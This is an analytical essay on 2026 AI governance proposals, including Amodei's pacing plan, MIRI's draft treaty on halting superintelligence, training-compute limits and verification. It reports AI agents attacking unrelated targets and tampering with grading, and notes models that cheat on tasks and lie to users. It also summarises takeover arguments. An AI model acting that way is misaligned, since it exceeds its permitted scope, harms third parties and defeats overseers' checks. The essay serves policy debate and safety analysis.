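OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks in an environment with a leak, so the failure was partly one of ordinary computer security. But the leak does not explain why the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task or tampered with the grading. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within bounds. Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, similarly wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

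How hard the problem will be to fix is another matter. Let *R* be the time researchers need to align critically capable models, *T* the time they have at the present pace and *E* the extra time that pacing provides. Pacing turns failure into success only if

*T* < *R* ≤ *T* + *E*.

If *R* is less than *T*, the work would be finished anyway. If *R* is several decades, as Barnett and Scher fear, a year or two will not be enough. The incidents suggest that *R* is not close to zero, but we cannot tell from them whether it is two years or twenty. Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He assumes that models will become more capable and no better aligned. His worry is reasonable, but it gives us little basis for estimating how long alignment would take if researchers had more time.

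### Which of Amodei's premises changed

Amodei devised the entente strategy, which required democracies to scale up AI quickly. His later texts therefore show which premises can lead someone to move from one policy towards another.

| Premise | January 2026 | September to November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk | Real, but disaster is not inevitable | A more capable swarm, no better aligned, could be catastrophic; safe AI is still possible | More urgent |
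| Takeoff speed | A decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years | "Drastically faster" progress since the summer, driven by AI building AI | Faster |
| Feasibility of coordination | Stopping or slowing substantially is untenable, because autocracies would carry on | Democracies can slow together; China might join in some limits | Partly more hopeful |
| Need for a democratic lead | Essential | Essential | None |

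He states the first two rows explicitly, writing that "two things have convinced me" and then describing recursive self-improvement and Hugging Face. In June he had already argued that government should have the power to intervene when a company wants to deploy a dangerous system. In September he also wanted to limit the pace of development.

Whether Amodei also changed his mind about the feasibility of a slowdown has to be inferred. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, sees a reversal, because in January Amodei had considered slowing down fundamentally impossible. The change seems smaller, because in January he had also said that democracies could slow down slightly if a chip shortage held their rivals back, and in September he still limited any slowdown to the size of the American lead. By then he had gained confidence that competing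 American companies could slow down together, and some hope of limited agreements with China.

The premise about China did not change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause had been the highest of his four levels of agreement with China. He might see a pause as a last resort, but he also gives two reasons against pausing that do not involve China: AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, China is only part of his disagreement with those who want a halt.

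Amodei's example shows that someone can expect faster progress without favouring racing. It does not show that faster progress alone leads to restraint, because he also became more worried about alignment in the same months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. These interests do not make his argument wrong, but they matter because much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies themselves.

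### How much time the lead allows

Amodei's limit on slowing down creates a problem for his own target. Let *L* be the American lead and *C* the delay on China's side, whether Beijing agrees to it or export controls impose it. The United States can add *E* months to its own development without falling behind only if

*E* ≤ *L* + *C*.

Amodei wants *E* to be 12 to 24 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November he estimated American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If *E* is 12 months and the lead is also 12 months, *C* can be zero, but the United States then uses up its whole lead and reaches the critical level at the same time as China. If *E* is 24 months and the lead is only 6, China has to be delayed by 18 months. Any lead that the coalition keeps for military superiority shortens the possible slowdown.

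Some of Amodei's critics think the United States has more room to slow down. Mowshowitz believes that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, slower American progress would also give them less to copy. Slowing down is much less dangerous when the country behind can copy quickly but cannot lead.

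Amodei proposes enlarging *L* and *C* with chip controls, better security and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express describes a tension between slowing down and trying to widen the lead. The two are compatible in principle, since a larger lead allows a longer slowdown, but the restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate.

The same column describes a model of an AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four variables are the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, telling Beijing what happened at Hugging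 Face might do more for an agreement than another round of chip controls.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accuses Amodei of a deeper contradiction, fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey China. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects will face the alignment risks, and that if they avoid them, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, and by how much, before it could dominate anyone.

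### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Neither the letter nor the September essay specifies a rate of progress. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

In November Amodei made a more definite proposal, a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

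The effect of the wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. If building takes *G* days and the wait lasts *w* days, the full cycle takes *G* + *w* days, assuming that companies cannot make useful progress during the wait. The table uses two illustrative values of *G*.

| Time to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
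| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (four times as long) |

A fixed wait between model generations slows development most when AI research is moving fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

Companies could get around the wait by using older models to develop the next one, or by releasing many small improvements, none of which seemed to advance the frontier. The exception for safety research also requires someone to decide which research is about safety, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

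### Would the companies slow down together?

In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that industry leaders thought they might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk doing so alone. Events later that year support only part of this view.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay almost immediately, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Musk's support was limited, however. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse but not slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies.

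Some companies delayed training or releases. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models.

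So a leading company can slow down alone for some weeks without serious harm. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. But six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Longer delays would give such competitors more time to overtake, which is why Amodei wants rules that also cover unwilling companies.

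Others deny that the industry needs common rules. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied a general slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns. The New Indian Express claims that he and the heads of Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three companies. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser on AI, says that the leading companies do not need permission to slow down and that legal liability already gives them reason to be careful.

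The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for that view. The agents harmed a third party, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company. A court could still make OpenAI pay for the damage, but only after the harm was done, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

A licensing system could protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative warns that only rich firms could afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a separate concern, asking who would restrain the officials with power over a kill switch. These objections are reasons to design the rules carefully and keep them narrow, but they do not show that competing companies would slow down enough without rules.

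### Evaluators and the White House accord

Companies have made the most progress on evaluators. Anthropic had begun working with them by late November, but Mowshowitz wrote in December that companies were not giving evaluators the full access that an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for the regulator, while an AI company chooses and contracts its own evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing could find that a company had broken its promises and have no way to make it stop.

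The US government could impose the penalties, and it has already shown that it can restrict access to models. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These interventions applied to finished models, but pacing would require similar power over training.

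President Trump did not want to use it that way. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign. The accord supports Amodei's first step but does almost nothing to advance his second.

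### Talks with China

China's initial reaction was no more favourable than Trump's. The state-owned Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A reader's letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that describing China as a "grave danger" leaves Western politicians less room to negotiate with it. Falcucci suggests instead emphasising what both countries stand to lose.

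After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, according to Reuters. In his November essay, Amodei praises the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. Such a channel can help contain an accident, and it might persuade each government that the other takes the danger seriously. But it restrains neither side, so it provides little evidence about whether one would match the other's restraint.

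The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Verification is likely to be the hardest part of an agreement to slow development. Amodei's model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express replies that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It considers the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a better model, because that treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. By that standard, the first agreements with China should cover what inspectors can already check.

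### The premises of pacing

The letter's signatories need only assume that a slowdown might become necessary and that the tools for one are worth preparing, whereas Amodei's recommendation to slow down now requires assuming much more.

| Premise | Status | If we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research and may outrun oversight | Stated; much of the evidence comes from the companies | Ordinary testing may keep up without a slowdown |
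| More capable models with today's faults could cause a catastrophe | Stated; the 2026 incidents show the faults, not the scale of future harm | The extra time is worth less |
| Alignment needs more time than racing allows, but only about a year or two more | Implied; the incidents do not show how long it will take | Pacing is either unnecessary or too short |
| Companies will use the extra time for safety | Implied; evaluators are supposed to check | Dangerous models arrive later but no safer |
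| Companies will not slow down enough without common rules | Stated; their own pauses have lasted weeks | Agreements and laws are unnecessary |
| Governments will enforce a slowdown | Needed; the White House accord is voluntary | The least cautious company sets the pace |
| Someone can measure and limit the pace of AI research | Needed; the letter says the tools do not yet exist | Companies and states can evade any agreement |
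| The American lead, plus any delay on China's side, covers the slowdown | Stated as a limit; the estimated lead is at most just long enough | China overtakes, or the slowdown has to be shorter |
| A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of continuing | Stated by Amodei; absent from the letter's request | Democracies could slow down by more than their lead |
| AI's benefits make slowing better than stopping | Stated | A halt might be the better policy |

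## An international halt on superintelligence

Amodei's case for pacing assumes that an extra year or two could be enough for developers to make much more capable models safe. Researchers at MIRI think this work may take decades and that nobody should build superintelligence until it is finished. They have drafted the treaty this would require, with numerical limits on training, rules for AI chips and a procedure for stopping countries that break it.

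### Why it may not matter who wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a shorter version of the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

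1. Developers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. Automated training sets billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read from them why the AI made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal.
2. Training is therefore likely to produce capable AIs with goals that their developers did not intend.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would take control from people. It might kill them to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
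4. The hardest problems will probably appear only in AIs so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so developers cannot learn by trial and error.
5. Solving these problems in advance may take decades.
6. So nobody should build superintelligence until researchers have solved them.

Nothing here depends on which country builds the AI, so a lead would help only if it lasted as long as the research.

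Scher and colleagues cite easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These failures support the second step, but they don't show that disaster is nearly certain, which depends heavily on the fourth step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had serious faults, but people could still stop them and study what had gone wrong. If most of the important faults appear this early, developers may be able to learn from them after all.

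AI systems might also do the research in much less than decades. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problems quickly, while stronger ones would be dangerous to build. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, AI agents outdid human researchers on faults that a benchmark can measure, but the reply concerns problems that no benchmark measures. Scher and colleagues also accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they want an agreement that can last longer if necessary.

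### A weaker premise for the same ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

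They need not believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, only that developers should have to show it is safe before they build it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, says that this is a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

A simple comparison shows how such different beliefs can support one policy. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if the world goes ahead now and *p*′ the chance after a halt. Let *V* be the value of everything a disaster would destroy and *C* the cost of the halt. If every country halts together, the halt is worthwhile when

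(*p* − *p*′) × *V* > *C*.

Yudkowsky and Soares think *p* is close to 1, so almost any sacrifice is acceptable. But if *p* is only 10 percent and a halt would reduce it to 2 percent, the halt is still worth sacrificing up to 8 percent of everything at stake. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. In the version of their paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice.

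The two premises lead to different conclusions if a rival refuses to stop. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly escape control has no reason to race, because winning the race would be as bad as losing it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might support a halt that includes China but prefer racing to letting China go ahead alone. Many more people can support a halt on the weaker premise, but their support depends more on others keeping the agreement.

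The conditions for ending the halt differ too. Under the Statement, the prohibition could end within a few years if scientists and the public were satisfied. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

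The institute published an American poll together with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people can reject unregulated development without having a view on a race. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of support for a halt, but it comes from a poll by an organisation campaigning for one, and it does not show how many people would accept the drawbacks.

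### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Their draft has four main rules:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, and use only methods on an approved list; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
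| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Companies already train models well above these limits. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* adds that about 30 had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model with even a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

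The authors would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computing used in training instead. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. Their precedent for limits below present levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Aschenbrenner uses the same treaty as an example of an unstable agreement. Both can be right, since governments may give up weapons and later resume the competition.

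### Finding the chips

A limit on training cannot be enforced unless inspectors know where the chips are. Each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

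An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so a run of *F* FLOP on *n* chips takes about

*F* / (*n* × 10¹⁵) seconds.

Scher and colleagues use this to compare clusters of different sizes, and also suggest when authorities should have registered each:

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
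| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would register all but the largest clusters shortly before they could complete a banned run. The largest are the easiest to find because satellites can see them and they use as much electricity as a small city. The legal text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but the proposal's schedule allows two years for the smallest.

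Newly made chips are easier to track than those already sold. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Intelligence agencies would have to find these, since sales records alone would not show where they ended up.

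Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slow cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

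These checks cannot easily show what a finished model is being used for. In 2025 the authors thought it was not obvious that existing AIs could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. The AI-written code and automated alignment experiments of 2026 make that view harder to defend. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict how existing models are used, which the authors warn would require more invasive monitoring.

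### Why research has to stop too

The most controversial part of the draft is its ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling the authorities. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the authors consider both impractical and wrong. The research ban would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 17 percent a year for the limits to last 30 years without being lowered. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about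 seven.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips and chipmaking methods. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people and check where they work. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research, and Scher and colleagues see this as a model for helping researchers who lose their jobs because of the ban.

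A halt would be hardest to enforce on research that needs few people and little computing power. A large secret programme would leave traces, but three researchers with a new idea might not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the MIRI agreement and examines how authorities could check compliance with a research ban, but leaves open which research to prohibit. That choice affects how hard the ban will be to check, because much of the research that makes AI safer also makes it more useful.

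### Detection before breakout

The agreement does not require the United States and China to trust each other. It does require each to be able to catch the other in time. If detecting a violation takes *d* days, responding to it takes *r* days and a breakout takes *b* days, the agreement can stop a cheat only if

*d* + *r* < *b*.

The low training limit gives the other side time to notice a violation and act. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, a data centre with 100,000 chips would break the rules after three hours but would need nearly four months to finish training. Two years of algorithmic progress at the earlier rate would reduce those four months to 13 days.

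Adding chips during a pause also shortens the time a country would need to break out of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but continue to double their computing power every six months. One country is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from those ideas as it catches up, so at the start of the pause it would need 12 months to secretly reach the level where the leader stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

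As this window shrinks, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. These results show that a pause can become fragile even while both sides obey it, but they don't forecast how long a real agreement would last. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and several come from another group's scenario.

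The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the coalition limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because computing power grows, so a limit that kept total computing power constant would stop the shrinking. The draft makes this limit optional, but a halt lasting decades would probably depend on it. Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would go further, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the useful work that present models do.

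A more basic problem is that either the United States or China could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Such inspections need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries. Refusing would look suspicious, and each country would also have its own spies and satellites, as well as informants, whom the draft protects with offers of asylum. But in the most important cases, the treaty's inspectors could only confirm what the accused government was willing to show them.

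*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical means of enforcing agreements that control chips. It covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement. That gap matters little at first but would matter more as algorithms improved.

### Sanctions, then force

The coalition would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack.

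The threat also applies to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

A coalition led by the United States and China could probably carry out such threats against most countries. The authors' precedents are the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and the attacks did not always have lasting success. The authors acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

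If the United States or China cheated, the Executive Council could do little, because its decisions require both to agree. The other country would have to act on its own evidence, and the council would review any attack afterwards. In that case the agreement relies on the same threat as MAIM, with the same danger of nuclear war. But it has clearer limits, declared sites and inspectors, so each country would know more about what the other was doing before deciding whether to attack. Abecassis, who helped to write the agreement, criticised MAIM for needing transparency before it had any, and these measures would provide that transparency first.

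### Armed forces, temptation and power

Armed forces may refuse to give up the capabilities that the agreement bans. MIRI's argument gives them a good reason not to want a superintelligence, since a weapon that nobody controls is useless. But the limit on training would also stop them from developing many systems short of superintelligence that they might well be able to control, including much better tools for hacking and intelligence analysis. Scher and colleagues include these systems because nobody can tell in advance which models are dangerous, and because AGI might quickly produce something stronger. Military leaders could accept both reasons and still worry that an enemy would keep a secret programme.

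The proposal would reassure armed forces by allowing less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automated checks. But a military data centre is also the most natural place to hide a violation. According to research by Coe and Vaynman, which Gan cites, arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's calculation leaves out this risk, so it may make agreement look easier than it is.

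Even a government with no military objection to a halt might be unwilling to give up the advantage of building superintelligence first. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disputes the view that a pause could not last because the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other. Aschenbrenner makes the same objection to treaties, arguing that the first country to break out of one might win outright. Scher and colleagues answer that the advantage is illusory because a race to superintelligence ends badly for everyone.

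That answer works only for leaders who accept MIRI's view of alignment, rather than trusting their own engineers to solve the problem. A president who signed the agreement out of fear might have a successor who thought the fear exaggerated. The authors recognise this, which is one reason they want the threat of force to be explicit. They also suggest stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make a breakout much harder, but each country would have to accept that its rival could shut down its AI at any time, including during an unrelated war.

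The agreement would give some people a great deal of power. Two governments would control which AI systems the world may develop, amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Within each country, officials would monitor data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence.

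This reply is in tension with the rest of their case, because an obedient superintelligence can exist only if someone solves alignment, which they think unlikely on the present path. The reply gives people who expect alignment to succeed a strong reason to fear racing, and it might persuade them to support a halt without sharing MIRI's pessimism. For those who expect alignment to fail, the relevant comparison is between the agreement's dangers and extinction.

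The halt would also mean giving up some benefits of AI. Present models would remain available, and medical AI could continue to improve, but if Amodei is right about what more general systems could do for health and poverty, many people would die of diseases that such systems might have cured. The proposal acknowledges this loss, along with losses to industry and the end of America's lead. Whether the halt is worth these losses depends mainly on how likely disaster is and how much a halt would reduce that likelihood. A halt that lasted decades without bringing researchers closer to a solution would be very hard to justify to the people who had gone without those benefits.

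### Political support in 2026

Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. They repeated all three judgements in the proceedings version of July 2026. The plan's technical sufficiency has become less certain, because existing models now do more of the work of AI research. The American and Chinese governments still lack the political will to adopt it, though the proposal has gained support among legislators.

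By early September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British members of parliament and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban and pursue an international agreement (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*). US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

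A permanent ban is stricter than either MIRI or the Statement asks for, since both include conditions for ending the halt. More importantly, a national ban does not meet MIRI's requirement that every country stop. If the United States enacted one alone, it might gain only the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. The ban could still help if it persuaded other governments that America was serious, or if Congress made it conditional on similar laws elsewhere.

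Some people in the industry have moved closer to this position. In November, Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and now leads AI at Meta, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and asked companies to question whether it is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang himself asked the industry to act differently but did not ask for a treaty.

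MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public concern might quickly produce the missing support. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act before another warning shot. Until governments are ready for the full agreement, MIRI suggests that they start with joint promises and chip tracking, then add secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September resembles one of these steps, but the hardest ones, limits on training and foreign inspectors in data centres, still have to be negotiated.

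### The premises of a halt

| Premise | Status | If we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could arrive before researchers know how to control it | Stated | Governments could wait before stopping development |
| The risk is too high whoever builds it | Stated; near certainty in the book, while Scher and colleagues consider 10 percent enough | A lead might be worth having |
| Alignment may need decades | Stated as a possibility; the Statement does not require it | Pacing might provide enough time |
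| Limits on training and research can stop progress towards superintelligence | Stated; weaker now that existing models help with AI research | Capabilities keep growing under the agreement |
| Each side can detect a breakout in time to stop it | Stated as likely; the time available may shrink during the halt | Each has a reason to cheat first |
| The United States and China will both prefer a halt to trying to win | Needed; the authors say the political will does not yet exist | A national ban may buy only months |
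| Other countries will join, or the coalition can stop them | Stated | Another developer catches up, perhaps within a couple of years |
| Members will use force if sanctions fail, and the target will not escalate | The first part is stated; the second is a promise that members make in the treaty | The threat is a bluff, or it leads to war |
| The governments in charge will not abuse their powers, or the abuse will be less bad than the alternative | Stated, with some proposed safeguards | The halt could help to entrench authoritarian rule |
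| The reduction in risk is worth the benefits that people forgo | Stated | A halt may be possible but not worth its cost |

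## Where the five positions agree and disagree

The five positions rely on different numbers and kinds of claims, so their lists of premises are hard to compare directly. The table below compares the positions on the seven premises that explain most of the disagreement. Its labels show how each position's authors support a claim, not whether the claim is true. The entries for pacing follow Amodei, because the employees' letter assumes much less.

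| Premise | National project | Entente | MAIM | Pacing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AGI about 2027 (stated) | Powerful AI within a few years (stated) | No date, but soon enough to plan for now (implied) | Dangerous capabilities within about a year (stated) | 2020s or 2030s (stated) |
| Takeoff speed | Plausibly months (stated) | AI research by AI widens a lead (stated) | Months to years, so rivals can react (stated) | Speeding up as AI builds AI (stated) | Under a decade, perhaps far less (stated) |
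| Is a lead decisive? | Yes, even against nuclear powers (stated) | It gives military superiority (stated as an aim) | Sole control means dominance (stated) | China could dominate if it led (stated) | Only if someone aligns the AI (stated) |
| Alignment difficulty | Solvable within the spare lead (undefended) | Good odds with care (implied) | A full-speed recursion probably escapes control (stated) | A year or two more may be enough (implied) | May take decades (stated) |
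| Size and use of the lead | About two years, partly spent on safety (implied) | One to two years, won through chip controls (stated) | A large lead invites attack (stated) | It limits how far to slow down (stated) | Too short for the research (implied) |
| Reciprocity and verification | No stable treaty before victory (stated) | China yields under pressure (undefended) | Threats first, inspections later (stated) | Companies can agree, and China in part (stated) | Both powers will prefer to stop (undefended) |
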